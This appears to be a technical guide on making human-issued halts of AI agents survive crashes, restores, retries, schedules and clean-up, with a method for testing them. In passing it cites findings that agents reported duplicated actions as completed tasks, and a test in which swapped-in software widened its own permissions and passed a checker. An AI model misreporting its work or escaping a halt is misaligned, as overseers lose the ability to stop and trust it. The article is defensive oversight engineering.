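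Hermes has a better-protected marker for a different purpose. When a plugin runs a profile somewhere else, such as in a sandbox, the server must not run a second copy. The plugin creates a file outside the profile's folder, where the profile's process can't remove it. While that file exists, the server starts no agent for the profile, and an agent it had already created gets no further turns. Scheduled jobs don't run, and commands to chat with the profile or start a job exit with an explanation. The file records which plugin created it and when, and Hermes's functions for managing these files don't let a different plugin clear it. If Hermes can't read the file, it still keeps the profile from running.

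A halt record could use the same design, with a person's name in place of the plugin's. It would still need the check before each effect, because an agent could pay all the remaining invoices in a single turn before the marker stopped it.

### Recording what people wanted

Hermes's containers preserve a stop in another way, by recording the state of profiles on a permanent disk. Their supervisor, s6, keeps its list of services in temporary storage that is lost when the container restarts. According to Nous Research's *Hermes S6 Container Supervision*, which describes the June 2026 version, start-up code rebuilt the list from the state files on disk and started only the profiles whose last recorded state was "running". In an example log, it started one such profile and did not start another whose state was "stopped".

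This version of Hermes left a profile down if it had no record that the profile was running, whereas OpenClaw may start a run again if it has no record that the run ended. Hermes's default is safer for work such as payments, but someone then has to notice when a profile that should be running is not.

But "running" is only what the process was doing when it last saved its state. A process that receives SIGKILL can't change the file to "stopped", so a container restart would presumably start it again. A safer design stores the desired state separately from the observed one, and only an explicit command from a person may change the desired state:

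| Desired state | Observed state | Likely explanation | Action at start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Stopped | The process crashed or the machine restarted | Start it |
| Stopped | Running | The process died before it could save its state, or the stop failed | Keep it stopped and check for a surviving process |
| Stopped | Stopped | The stop worked | Keep it stopped |
| Unknown | Either | The record is missing or damaged | Keep it stopped and alert someone |

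s6 already makes a similar distinction while it is running. Its status command shows a repeatedly failing process as down but wanted "up", and doesn't show this for a process that a user has stopped. Later Hermes versions store part of this information in a file too. When the November version shuts down an old service for a single profile, it both tells s6 to stop the service and adds a file named `down`, so that restarting the supervisor doesn't revive it.

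It also helps if only one program can set the desired state. Otherwise the accountant's team could stop the server in one program while another was still set to keep it running. When a separate process manager controls OpenClaw, the administrator can set OpenClaw's supervisor mode to "external". OpenClaw then refuses its own service start and stop commands and directs the user to that manager.

### Storing the halt before confirming it

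A halt can also be lost while the software is saving it. Suppose the accountant clicks "stop" at 10:07, and the screen confirms the halt 200 milliseconds before the halt record is *durable* (able to survive a crash). If the machine crashes during those 200 milliseconds, the record may be lost even though the screen has confirmed the halt.

| Time after the click | Confirm first | Store first |
|---|---|---|
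| 50 ms | The screen shows "stopped" | The screen shows "stopping" |
| 150 ms | The machine crashes | The machine crashes |
| 250 ms | The record would have become durable | The record would have become durable |
| After the restart | There is no halt, and the accountant believes there is one | There is no halt, but the accountant never saw a confirmation and can try again |

Both versions lose the record, but only the first misleads the accountant. The system should store the halt, then block the run's effects, and only then acknowledge the halt to the person who issued it.

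If a machine crashes once a week at a random moment, the crash will fall inside a particular 200-millisecond gap about once in three million halts. The real risk is higher because crashes and halts often have the same cause. A malfunctioning agent may be using up the machine's memory when someone tries to stop it. An operator may also see "stopped" and immediately kill the process or switch off the machine to make sure the agent has stopped.

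To store the halt record durably, the software has to wait until the data is on disk, or on enough machines that it survives the loss of one. Data that has only reached the operating system's memory survives a process crash but not a power cut. If the gateway that checks tool calls reads the store before every effect, the stored record blocks the next effect without a separate step. If the gateway reuses an earlier answer for up to c seconds, the software has to wait c seconds before it confirms the halt, or get a confirmation from every gateway.

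The accountant may wait w + c for a confirmation, where w is the time needed to store the record and c is how long the gateway reuses answers. If w is 0.25 seconds and c is 5 seconds, that is 5.25 seconds. The halt needn't be slower, because the software can tell the running agent to stop as soon as the accountant clicks. The screen should show "stopping" until the confirmation arrives. If storing the record fails, the screen should show an error even if the agent shows no activity, because a restart could bring the agent back.

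Parking a Hermes profile follows the first part of this rule. The command writes `gateway.parked` before it contacts the server, so if the server crashes between the two steps, it finds the file when it starts again. If the order were reversed, a crash could leave the profile disconnected but without a file, and the next start would reconnect it.

OpenClaw's shutdown uses the same order to protect unfinished work. It allows up to ten seconds to save the markers before it aborts anything. If saving them takes longer, each main session's run can record, as it ends, that it should resume. If that write also fails, the saved run identity still makes the run eligible for recovery.

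A run that a user has stopped must not restart, so OpenClaw has to clear the run's identity. If the server crashed after the stop but before that change was saved durably, the run would presumably look interrupted and start again. For a typed `/stop`, OpenClaw waits for pending changes to the subagents' session records before it returns the result. A separate halt record, stored before the abort, would protect the main run too.

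The order also matters when an agent starts another process, because a halt can reach only the processes that the system has recorded. OpenClaw can run the coding agent Codex as a child process, and it saves the identities of the parent and the child before it lets the child begin work. If a hard stop kills the server but leaves the child running, OpenClaw can find the child later and end it.

### Other ways stopped work can wake up

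Even if a restart doesn't resume the halted run, other saved work can start the task again, most directly through queued messages. OpenClaw saves messages that arrive while an agent is busy, and after a restart or crash it runs them in their original order. If a supplier wrote "please pay invoice 15 today" at 10:05, running that message could restart the payments.

Any new message can have the same effect. In the August version of Hermes, a server that shut down during a task told the user to send a message to resume the session. An accountant who replied "What happened to the payments?" could restart the payments.

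Schedules need their own check, as they do in Temporal. Hermes looks for due jobs every 60 seconds. OpenClaw's normal session recovery excludes scheduled jobs because its scheduler has separate rules for retrying interrupted jobs and catching up on missed ones. A payment job that was due at 10:15, while the server was down, might therefore run soon after 10:30. The documentation for the restart token doesn't mention scheduled jobs, so changing the token may not stop them.

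When a subagent finishes, it can restart a parent that someone has stopped, because its result normally starts a new turn for the parent. OpenClaw therefore discards pending wake-ups when someone stops the parent, but keeps the results for people to read.

Stopping only the subagent may not be enough either, because the parent can start a replacement to do the missing work. In July, OpenClaw resumed interrupted subagents with their original tasks, and in October it still resumed them in their own sessions. By late November it generally left them stopped and told the parent to check their work, after which the parent could start new ones. A halt on the whole task covers both resumed and replacement subagents.

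Some effects can occur without the agent running again. Hermes saves each final reply before sending it, and if a crash interrupts the delivery, Hermes sends the reply again when it next starts, with up to three attempts within 24 hours. Suppose the agent's reply tells a supplier that a payment is on its way, and the accountant halts the run before the reply goes out. The server could still send it after a restart. The delivery software should therefore check the halt record before it sends anything from its queue.

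Repair tools can also restart a server that someone stopped deliberately. On macOS, the September version of `openclaw doctor --fix`, OpenClaw's command for diagnosing and repairing an installation, left a stopped server stopped. The November version starts it after a successful repair, provided that its service belongs to the current installation. If the accountant's team had stopped the server at 10:07, a colleague who ran a routine repair at noon could restart it, and OpenClaw would then resume the interrupted payments unless the token had changed.

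In OpenClaw, revoking a person's access can act as an emergency halt on the work they requested. After a restart, OpenClaw checks that the person still has access before it resumes a session, runs a queued message or delivers a subagent's result. If an administrator has revoked that access, the work doesn't continue, and OpenClaw won't substitute another person's permission.

It also blocks that person's unrelated work, and sessions without a human requester would pass the check because they use the system's own permission. But the same point in the code is a good place to read a halt record. If OpenClaw looked up the task there as well as the person, one halt could stop the resumed run, the queued message and the subagent's result. The scheduler and the delivery queue would still have to be covered separately.

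## Choosing between a halt that expires and one that lasts until lifted

A halt with a time limit can survive every crash and restore and still end too early. Once the limit passes, a restored agent may act again even if nobody has looked into the problem. A builder therefore has to decide whether a halt should have a limit and, if so, what the system should do when that limit passes.

### What an expired halt leads to

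When a halt's time runs out, the system can let the agent continue, end the run, or keep the run stopped and alert a person. Documentation may call any of these a timeout, although their risks differ greatly.

In Prefect, a system for running Python workflows, a paused run fails if nobody resumes it in time. According to Prefect's *flow_runs*, the function `pause_flow_run` lets tasks already under way continue but prevents new ones from starting until someone resumes the run. The time limit is one hour unless the developer sets another. By contrast, the pause in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* resumes execution after its timeout, even if the run is unattended.

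Prefect can retry failed runs, so a team should check whether its retry settings would restart a run that failed this way.

Defaults can also change. Prefect has a second function, `suspend_flow_run`, which also shuts down the run's process. In September 2025, Prefect's guide listed the same one-hour limit for suspended runs. Prefect has since removed that default, so a suspended run now waits until someone resumes it. A team that relied on the old default to dispose of unwanted runs could, after upgrading, accumulate suspended runs that anyone can restart. Setting the limit explicitly avoids this.

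### A weekend with a 24-hour limit

Suppose an agent issues ten customer refunds an hour, day and night. At 18:00 on Friday, a manager halts it for 24 hours because some refunds look too large. The halt expires at 18:00 on Saturday, but the team doesn't review the problem until 09:00 on Monday, 39 hours later. If the agent then resumes as soon as the halt expires, it issues 390 refunds before the review.

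More generally, if the review happens D hours after the halt, the limit is L hours, and the agent takes r actions an hour, the number of unreviewed actions is

r × max(0, D − L).

An ordinary weekend makes D 63 hours, and a public holiday on Monday makes it 87.

| Limit | Unreviewed refunds, ordinary weekend | Unreviewed refunds, holiday weekend |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 390 | 630 |
| 72 hours | 0 | 150 |
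| 96 hours | 0 | 0 |

A longer limit helps, but it may still run out if someone is ill or the review takes longer than planned. A limit long enough to cover every such delay is nearly a latched halt, except that it can end before anyone has fixed the fault.

The main objection to expiry is that it lets an agent resume without anyone's approval. The manager chose 24 hours because she expected someone to look at the refunds by then. Nobody did, and the halt expired anyway. Some problems, such as an overloaded server, go away by themselves, but a fault in how an agent calculates refunds will still be there on Saturday evening.

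A latching halt can also cause harm. Suppose a hospital pharmacy has an agent that reorders medicines as stock runs low, at about two orders an hour. A technician halts it at 18:00 on Friday after an odd order, establishes by 19:00 that the order was correct, and goes home without lifting the halt. Nobody notices until 09:00 on Monday, 62 hours after the order was found to be correct, and by then the pharmacy is missing 124 orders it needed. A 24-hour limit would have cut this to 23 hours and 46 orders. The two policies also differ by 39 hours in the refund example, but there the agent spends those hours doing harmful work, while here it fails to do needed work.

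A rough comparison covers the time between the limit and the review. Let p be the probability that the original problem remains, a the hourly harm if the agent works while it does, and b the hourly harm of the agent doing nothing. Letting the agent continue is better only if

p × a < b.

For the refund agent, p and a are high, and b is small because most customers can wait until Monday. In the pharmacy, p is close to zero and b could be a patient's missed treatment. Staff can sometimes lower b by doing the urgent work by hand, which makes a latched halt acceptable even for a needed service.

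Latched halts have other drawbacks. The only person allowed to lift one may be unreachable. Old halts can pile up until engineers treat them as clutter and start bypassing the check. People may also hesitate to press a stop button if a mistake could block a service all weekend. Authorizing more people to lift halts and keeping a clear list of those in force address most of these problems without a time limit.

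### Machines, markets and circuit breakers

Industrial machinery uses latched stops. Annex III of the EU's Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to hold until someone specifically overrides it. Releasing the stop must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

The international standard for emergency stops, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), has the same two rules and adds that no start command may work on the stopped operations until a person resets the stop. *Intended resetting*, a guide from the switch maker IDEC, explains that users must also inspect the machine for the cause of the stop before they release the switch. A time limit would be unsafe here, because the person who pressed the button may still have a hand in the machine.

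ISO also requires a design that lets people decide to press the button without considering the consequences. Asking for a duration before stopping an agent works against this. The system can instead stop the agent immediately and ask for a review time afterward.

EU law is more lenient about other stoppages. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after one if this creates no hazard. Agent software needs a similar distinction between a crash and a halt. Under a separate rule, a machine must not start unexpectedly when power returns after a failure.

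The controller that enforces a stop can also restart. PLCnext, a platform for industrial controllers, has an emergency-stop function that can block the machine after the safety controller starts up and after someone releases the stop button. The equivalent for agents is a gateway that blocks all effects after it restarts until it has read the halt store.

Agent software often lifts the halt and restarts the agent in one command, as Temporal's `unpause` does. With two commands, the manager could lift the halt and check which refunds are pending before restarting the agent.

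Stock markets use halts that expire. NYSE's *MWCB FAQ* describes three levels of market-wide halt, which begin when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. The first two last at least 15 minutes, and the third lasts for the rest of the trading day. The exchanges then run reopening auctions, which match waiting orders at a single price before normal trading resumes.

Expiry suits a market-wide halt because a falling index isn't a fault that someone must repair. Thousands of people watch the market and can use the 15 minutes to reconsider their orders, while a market that stayed closed would trap people who need to sell. None of this is true of a refund agent halted on a Saturday night, which also has no equivalent of the auction that controls the return to trading.

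The SEC, the US markets regulator, notes that the 7% and 13% halts can each occur only once a day, so after both have happened, a further fall can only trigger the halt that lasts for the rest of the day. A builder could copy this escalation for automatic pauses by letting the first one expire and making a second one on the same day last until lifted.

Even in markets, a halt over a specific problem ends when a responsible body acts, not after a set time as the market-wide halt does. A Federal Register notice (2026) describes rules under which exchanges must honor a halt declared by a stock's primary listing market. One exchange, Cboe EDGX, may resume trading once that market has resumed or given notice, according to PolicyRisk's *Cboe EDGX Revises Rules for Smoother Trading Halts*.

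An automatic retry suits a halt only if a successful retry would show that the original problem is gone. A software *circuit breaker* meets this condition. It stops a program from calling a service that keeps failing, then lets a trial call through after a delay. If the call succeeds, the service has recovered and normal traffic resumes. But if an agent was halted for issuing refunds of the wrong amount, a successful trial refund would not show that the problem was fixed, because the bank would process a wrong amount as readily as a correct one.

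### Designs between the two

A halt that lasts until lifted can have a review time, when the system alerts someone but keeps the agent stopped. If the pharmacy's halt had had a review time of 20:00 on Friday, the technician would have received a message two hours after the halt and could have lifted it from home. If he hadn't replied, the system could have alerted a colleague. The system should trigger the alert from the halt record, so that the alert survives a crash. If the alert fails anyway, the agent stays stopped.

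Reminders don't help when nobody can respond. A service that can't wait for a person needs either a manual substitute or an expiry rule that its owners agreed on before the emergency.

When a halt expires, the system can terminate the run instead of resuming it. If the refund run ended at 18:00 on Saturday, it would issue no unreviewed refunds, and the team would start a corrected run on Monday. This policy also stops old approval requests from piling up. In the forum thread *How long will a flow stay in Paused status while it waits*, a Prefect user described a workflow that runs every four hours and sometimes pauses for approval. After missing several pauses over a weekend, the user wanted to approve only the latest one. A limit that ended the older runs would clear most of the outdated requests automatically.

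The halt on the task must stay in force, though, or the next scheduled run would repeat the problem.

The system can put a time limit on the agent's permission to work instead of on the halt. Suppose the refund agent's permission lasts five minutes and a service renews it unless a halt is in force. After the manager's halt, the service stops renewing the permission, and the agent has to stop within five minutes. At one refund every six minutes, at most one more goes out. This works even if a network failure keeps stop messages from reaching the agent, as long as something outside the agent checks the permission before each refund.

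The protection depends on who renews. A service that renews automatically guards against lost connections, but it will keep renewing through a fault that nobody has noticed. If a person has to renew, the agent can work only while someone is watching. Similarly, when a machine must run with a guard removed, the Machinery Regulation allows its dangerous functions to work only while an operator keeps holding the control. The first hour after a halt is lifted is a good time to require renewal by a person, because nobody yet knows whether the repair worked.

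Renewable permissions, often called *leases*, are easy to get wrong. Prefect uses them to limit how many runs can proceed at once. Its release notes, including those for *3.8.8* (2026), list several lease fixes since July, including one for leases that the system revoked while they were still in use and one for leases held by callers that had already canceled.

A system can also block stale saved work from resuming automatically. *NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that shows why this might be useful. When one of the agent's sessions ends, a script saves a file with the last completed step, the next step and recovery instructions, and on restart the agent reads the file and continues from that point. So if someone ends a session to stop the work, the script also saves the instructions for continuing it.

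A builder could require a person's approval to resume saved work more than 24 hours old. If the refund agent's server crashed on Friday and restarted on Monday morning, the agent would need approval to resume from Friday's file. But if the server restarted at 18:20 on Friday, the agent would still continue without approval, so the rule is only a backstop for a lost halt.

The work's age has to be counted from the last time a person started or approved it. NORA's script writes a new file whenever a session ends, so if age were counted from the latest file, the work of an agent that restarted and crashed twice a day would never look more than twelve hours old.

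Work that stays halted for weeks can become unusable. If developers change the format of the saved state while a run is waiting, the new code can't read the old checkpoint, and the run gets stuck every time someone tries to resume it, according to MongoDB's *State & Persistence* (2026). The run's short-lived access tokens may also expire. MongoDB treats this as a reliability problem, but it offers some protection when a run is halted, as long as the recovery software doesn't fetch a new token automatically. After a long halt, it may be better to end the run, keep the halt on the task, and start a new run once someone has fixed the cause.

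When a person halts an agent whose actions have irreversible effects, the best default is a halt that lasts until lifted, with reminders. It is also reasonable to end the run after a few days. Letting the agent continue after a set time is defensible if the pause was automatic and the system can test whether its cause has gone, or if the service's owners decided in advance that stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

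### How recovery distorts a time limit

A halt can expire during an outage, when nobody can use the time it was meant to provide. Suppose the servers fail at 20:00 on Friday, two hours after the manager's halt, and return at 08:00 on Sunday. The halt ended on Saturday evening, so the restarted agent finds no halt and begins issuing refunds while the staff are still dealing with the outage. Under a safer rule, a halt whose limit passed during an outage stays in force until a person confirms that it should end.

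Restoring a snapshot of a whole machine can also cause errors, because the machine's clock may briefly show the time of the snapshot. If the machine is restored at 10:30 but its clock reads 10:00, a permission that ended at 10:05 looks valid again. A clock that runs ahead ends an expiring halt too soon.

A countdown is worse than a deadline because a restart can reset it. If the software stores "24 hours from start-up" instead of "Saturday at 18:00", each restart begins the 24 hours again. The same mistake in a five-minute permission would let an agent that crashes and restarts every four minutes keep running indefinitely.

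| What goes wrong | Effect on an expiring halt | Effect on a permission that needs renewal |
|---|---|---|
| The clock is behind | The agent stays stopped too long | The agent can work too long |
| The clock is ahead | The agent can restart too early | The agent stops too early |
| A restart resets the countdown | The agent stays stopped too long | The agent can work too long |
| The limit passes during an outage | The agent can restart without a review | The agent stays stopped until someone or something renews the permission |

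The remedy for clock errors is to store each deadline as a date and time outside the agent's machine and compare it with a clock that the agent's recovery does not affect. If the halt store makes the comparison, restoring the agent can't change the result. The store's clock can also be wrong, so the store should save the latest time it has seen and refuse effects if its clock later shows an earlier time.

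The system should also check the deadline before each effect instead of relying on a background job. Prefect's *pause_expirations* describes a server process that finds paused runs past their deadline and marks them as failed. Prefect's 2024 code compares a stored deadline with the current time to do this. If that process is down, an overdue run presumably stays paused. Prefect 3.8.8, released in October 2026, made the process go through all runs, which suggests it could previously miss some.

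This delay does little harm in Prefect because an overdue run does no work while it waits. It would be dangerous if a system of renewable permissions relied on the background job to stop the agent, because a job that ran an hour late would let the agent keep working for an extra hour.

The run's own time limits may also keep counting during a halt, as Temporal's do during a pause. Prefect warns that if a pause outlasts the limit on the whole run, the run might fail even after someone resumes it.

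### When clean-up deletes the halt first

A latched halt has no time limit, but a clean-up rule can give it one by accident. Suppose a company deletes halt records after 30 days and checkpoints after 90. An engineer who restores a 60-day-old checkpoint finds no halt, even though nobody lifted it.

Expiry rules are common because saved state takes up space. AWS recommends that checkpoints expire after a set time and that software delete them when a workflow completes. Deleting checkpoints helps maintain a halt, since a deleted checkpoint can't be used to restart anything, but only if the halt record outlasts the checkpoints. MongoDB's post warns that recovery can restore the wrong thing when data with different lifetimes shares one expiry rule.

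A halt record has to outlast every copy of the work it covers, including backups and any execution that a service can still restart, such as one aborted in AWS Step Functions within the last 14 days. Keeping the halt record and each checkpoint for the same 30 days isn't enough. If an accountant halts an invoice run at 10:07 and an investigator copies its checkpoint at noon, the copy will expire almost two hours after the halt record.

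The simplest rule is that automatic clean-up never deletes a halt that nobody has lifted. Halt records are small, so keeping them takes little storage. Deleting all of a task's saved work first would not make it safe to delete the task's halt, because a schedule could start the same task without a checkpoint. If the system uses halt epochs, clean-up must not delete the current minimum either.

Clean-up can also damage a run that people want to resume. According to Prefect's guide, a suspended workflow reruns its code from the beginning when resumed, using stored results to avoid repeating finished tasks. If clean-up deleted those results during a long halt, the resumed run could issue its earlier refunds again.

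### Why a lift must name its halt

Recovery software may deliver a request to lift a halt more than once. Suppose the accountant's application sends a lift request at 11:15, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The application will probably send the request again. If someone has set a new halt in the meantime, the second copy could lift it.

| Time | Event | The lift names only the run | The lift names the halt |
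|---|---|---|---|
| 10:07 | The accountant sets halt A | Stopped | Stopped |
| 11:15 | The application lifts the halt but gets no reply | Allowed to run | Allowed to run |
| 11:20 | The accountant finds another wrong bank account and sets halt B | Stopped | Stopped |
| 11:21 | The application sends the 11:15 request again | Allowed to run | Stopped |

If a request to lift halt A arrives twice, the second copy has no effect because A is already gone. A request to "lift the halt on this run" removes every halt in force when it arrives, so a second copy would also remove any halt placed after the first copy arrived.

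The second copy can arrive much more than a minute later, because a message queue or workflow replay may resend the request after a crash, perhaps when the servers come back up after a weekend.

Prefect's interface has this gap. A developer can give a pause a key, which prevents the same pause from happening twice. But the function that resumes a run takes only the run's identifier and optional input, so the caller can't specify which pause to end. A team that used these pauses as halts would have to wrap that function in its own resume command that requires the halt's identifier.

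Expiry timers need the identifier too. Suppose the manager sets a 24-hour halt on Friday at 18:00, lifts it at 19:00, and sets a latched halt at 20:00 after finding a worse problem. If the first timer is still running and is set to release the run, the latched halt will end on Saturday at 18:00.

The identifiers must never repeat. If the halt store numbers halts in order and an operator restores it from last night's backup, the store may give a new halt a number it already used today, such as 43. An old request to lift the first halt 43 would then lift the new one. Giving each halt a long random identifier avoids this.

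An interface can still offer a button that lifts several halts at once. Pressing it should send the identifiers of the halts shown on the screen, so that a halt set a moment later stays in force.

Factories do something similar with padlocks. ISO's standard requires that an emergency stop be reset intentionally, but IDEC points out that it doesn't require protection against an unintended reset. IDEC therefore suggests that when several people are working in a danger zone, each put a padlock on the stop switch and keep the key. Each worker can remove only their own padlock, and the machine can't restart until all the padlocks are off.

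## Testing whether a halt survives recovery

A team can test a halt by connecting the agent to a fake bank, halting a run, forcing a recovery and counting the payments that follow. Waiting for real use to reveal a fault takes too long, because a fault appears only when a halt and a recovery coincide.

### The halt invariant

An *invariant* is a condition that must hold whatever order events happen in. For halts, it is:

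No effect that a halt covers may begin after the system acknowledges the halt and before someone lifts it.

Checking this requires one numbered log that contains the effects, the acknowledgment and the lift. Write a for the number of the acknowledgment, l for the number of the lift, and b(x) for the number at which effect x begins. The halt failed if any effect it covers has

a < b(x) < l.

If nobody has lifted the halt, every covered effect after *a* counts as a failure. Entry numbers are safer than clock times for ordering events, because two events can share a millisecond. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a language model, warns that such ties make tests unreliable.

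An effect begins when the gateway lets the call through. A payment that the gateway allowed before the acknowledgment, but that is still on its way to the bank, is *in flight*, and the test should list it separately. Three rules keep this category from hiding failures:

- Every payment in flight must match a gateway entry from before the acknowledgment. A payment with no gateway entry has bypassed the gateway and counts as a failure.
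- A retry is a new effect, even if it repeats the same call.
- The test waits until each payment in flight has succeeded or failed before it reports a result.

*Stop Means Stop* uses a stricter condition, under which no effect may land after the caller has seen the stop. In its tests of Temporal, a step that sent no heartbeats completed its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation, while the same step with heartbeats caused no effect. The late effect would count as in flight under the invariant above, but as a failure under the stricter condition.

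A system can meet the stricter condition by delaying its acknowledgment until every step in progress has finished. That works if the bank answers within seconds. If a step can run for an hour, it is better to acknowledge the halt promptly and show the accountant that one payment is still in progress.

### Twenty combinations to test

The team first lists every recovery path. Joshi recommends tests that check every registered tool, command and setting, and fail if any lacks a declaration. The same method can keep the list of recovery paths complete, with a test that fails if any command, timer or queue that can start a run isn't linked to a test that covers it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that saved instructions and programs the agent launched can also continue or restart the work.

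Suppose the invoice agent runs inside a workflow engine and also saves checkpoints. It has five recovery paths: a crash restart (which replays the workflow history), a restore of an earlier checkpoint, a retry, a reset and a scheduled wake-up. For each path, the test issues a halt at four moments.

| When the halt arrives | How the test creates this moment | Payments allowed after the acknowledgment |
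|---|---|---|
| Before a step | The agent has paid invoice 14, and the test pauses it before invoice 15 | None |
| During an effect | The fake bank has received the request for invoice 15 but delays the payment | Invoice 15, once |
| Between an effect and its checkpoint | The bank has paid invoice 15, and the test pauses the agent before it saves that fact | None |
| While the run is already down | The test kills the process and then issues the halt | None |

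Five paths and four moments make 20 combinations, or *cells*. The tests in the last row would detect a problem like the one in Helix version 6, where a stop request could reach only the process running the agent. Some cells need extra setup. For example, to test a retry before a step, the tester has to make the bank reject invoice 15 first so that a retry is waiting when the halt arrives.

### Running one cell

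1. Start a run with forty invoices, bring it to the chosen moment and hold it there.
2. Issue the halt with the same button or command that people use, and write the acknowledgment to the test's log.
3. Kill the process if it is still alive, then trigger the recovery path.
4. Confirm that the recovery actually happened.
5. Release anything the test was holding, and wait longer than the longest retry delay, timer or schedule interval.
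6. Count the payments that began after the acknowledgment, and look for processes that are still running.

The log has to be stored where the agent's recovery can't roll it back, such as on the fake bank's own machine. Otherwise a restore could erase the evidence of the payment it caused. Zhang and Liu kept such a ledger in their experiments, so that restoring a task didn't erase the record of earlier attempts.

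The agent's own report is not enough to show whether a halt survived recovery. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) examined 1,279 episodes in which an agent had duplicated an action. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain.

Counting payments too early can miss one, because the bank's current state doesn't include requests still on their way. In the same study, three models caused duplicates in 18% or 19% of episodes with a fault when the recovery method had access to the true current state. The rate fell to 12% when the method also had access to requests still on their way.

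A simulated clock can shorten the wait in step 5. Joshi used one to run minutes of retries in milliseconds, but found that it could hide a real delay in the installed application. Each cell therefore needs some runs in real time.

Searching for surviving processes matters because a stop can look complete when it isn't. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command in his own software. The software immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect in all three trials.

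### Ruling out accidental passes

A halted run passes the test if the agent does nothing, so a run in which the agent is simply broken passes too. For example, if the fake bank rejects the agent's password, no payments go out and every halt appears to work.

*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, handles a similar problem by checking each restored environment before the model may act. If the software rejects the restored history first, the benchmark reports that job separately. A halt test also needs a "no result" category. A run should pass only if the recovery software or the gateway logged a refusal that names the halt. A run that stayed down without such a log entry should count as "no result".

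The team should also keep a second, unhalted run paying invoices through the same gateway. Without this control, an effect could fail because of a general outage rather than a successful revocation, as Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) note in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. If the unhalted run stops too, the test is invalid.

The team can also check the tests by breaking the halt on purpose. Joshi plants one-line mistakes in a throwaway copy of the software to see whether the tests fail. Here the team could remove the halt check, or make the gateway treat a missing answer as "no halt". If all 20 cells still pass after either change, the tests can't be relied on to detect a broken halt.

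When two layers can each stop a run, disabling them one at a time shows which one is working. *Safe by Accident* (2026) used a similar method, crashing programs written by language models under two configurations that differed only in a guarantee supplied by a library. This separated the programs that were safe on their own from those the library had protected.

A good test also has to keep running as the software changes. Joshi's software can run in two ways, but the default tests covered only one. Nobody noticed that six test files and 32 recorded baselines for the other were failing.

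### Why a finished task is not a pass

Zhang and Liu tested whether checking the final result would reveal that an agent had restarted from the wrong place. They distinguish between the checkpoints a system has saved and those it is permitted to continue from.

Four of their challenges used scripted tasks with no language model, two editing a document and two transforming a table. Each saved a permitted checkpoint A, then a newer checkpoint B that the rules excluded, and then caused a failure. In half the challenges B had failed a check, and in the other half its structure was valid but a separate policy excluded it.

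Another 20 challenges used documents written by a model and stored in real files. In each, the model had removed something required from the approved document, such as a heading or a citation. Two recovery methods then received the same pair of documents. One restored the newest checkpoint, while the other restored the newest permitted one. The model then repaired whichever document was restored.

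| Challenges | Recovery method | Chose the permitted checkpoint | Restored it exactly | Final result valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 scripted | Newest saved | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 scripted | Newest permitted | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 20 with files | Newest saved | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 20 with files | Newest permitted | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The first method broke the rules every time, but the violations were not visible in the restores or the finished work, so a halt test has to score the restart itself.

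The test also needs its own record of which runs should be halted. In another experiment, Zhang and Liu replaced part of the software with a version that widened its own permissions. When the checker read the expected policy from that software, it accepted the forbidden action because the records matched. It rejected the run when it used a copy of the policy saved beforehand, although the action had already happened. Similarly, if a test reads the list of halted runs from the halt store and the store has lost the halt, the test will pass an agent that continues.

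In these small, controlled experiments, Zhang and Liu supplied the rules and built the challenges so that the newest checkpoint would be the wrong choice. The file challenges used four kinds of requirement, one local file and one pattern of failure. Perfect scores therefore show that the software followed its rules, but they don't measure how often real systems restart from the wrong place. These 24 challenges also used permissions recorded when the checkpoint was saved, so they don't test a halt issued later.

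### Testing that lifted work resumes

A system that never restarts anything would pass every halt test, so the team also has to test cases in which work must continue. Zhang and Liu did this with 18 cases in six groups of three. The cases in each group began with identical data, but the system had to continue in one and refuse in the other two. In one refusal case, the evidence supporting the checkpoint had expired, and in the other, the checkpoint was acceptable but the outcome of an earlier outside action was unknown. They ran each case twice, and the system made the right decision in all 36 runs, including the 12 in which it had to continue.

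For the invoice agent, the same checkpoint can support four tests:

| Halts on the run | Correct result after recovery |
|---|---|
| None | The agent pays the remaining invoices |
| Halt A in force | The agent pays nothing |
| Halt A lifted | The agent pays the remaining invoices |
| Halt A lifted, halt B in force | The agent pays nothing |

In the third test, the team should check that each remaining invoice goes out exactly once. If the system needs a separate command to restart a run after the halt is lifted, the test should issue it. The test should then crash the run again after its first new payment, to check that the lift survives recovery. If it didn't, legitimate work would stop every time a server restarted.

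### What 3,000 clean runs would show

Suppose the team runs each of the 20 cells 150 times, or 3,000 runs in all, and sees no failures. If a cell's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately

p = 3/n.

If none of 150 runs fails, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 3/150, or 2%, so the cell could still lose one halt in 50. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009) covers samples with no failures.

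Pooling all 3,000 runs gives a bound of 0.1% on the average failure rate across the 20 cells. One cell could fail 2% of the time, and the average would still be 0.1% if the other 19 never failed. If most real recoveries are crash restarts, the bounds for the crash-restart cells matter more than the average. Lowering each cell's bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 runs per cell, or 60,000 in all.

Each 2% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. For the team to be 95% confident in all 20 bounds at once, each has to rise to about 4%. Runs with no result don't count, so if 30 of a cell's 150 runs never restarted, its 2% bound rises to 3/120, or 2.5%.

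The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Repeating an identical scripted run 150 times adds almost no evidence, because the same code does the same thing each time. The team should vary the invoices, the model's responses, the server load and the exact timing.

### Forcing the order of events

Some faults appear only when two events happen in a particular order, which random test runs may never produce. Suppose a system has the write-order mistake described earlier and confirms a halt 200 milliseconds before storing it durably. If each test run lasts ten minutes and the crash comes at a random time, the crash will fall inside that gap about once in 3,000 runs. A team that made 3,000 such runs would still have a 37% chance of missing the fault. A test that pauses the program inside the gap and kills it there will find the fault on the first run.

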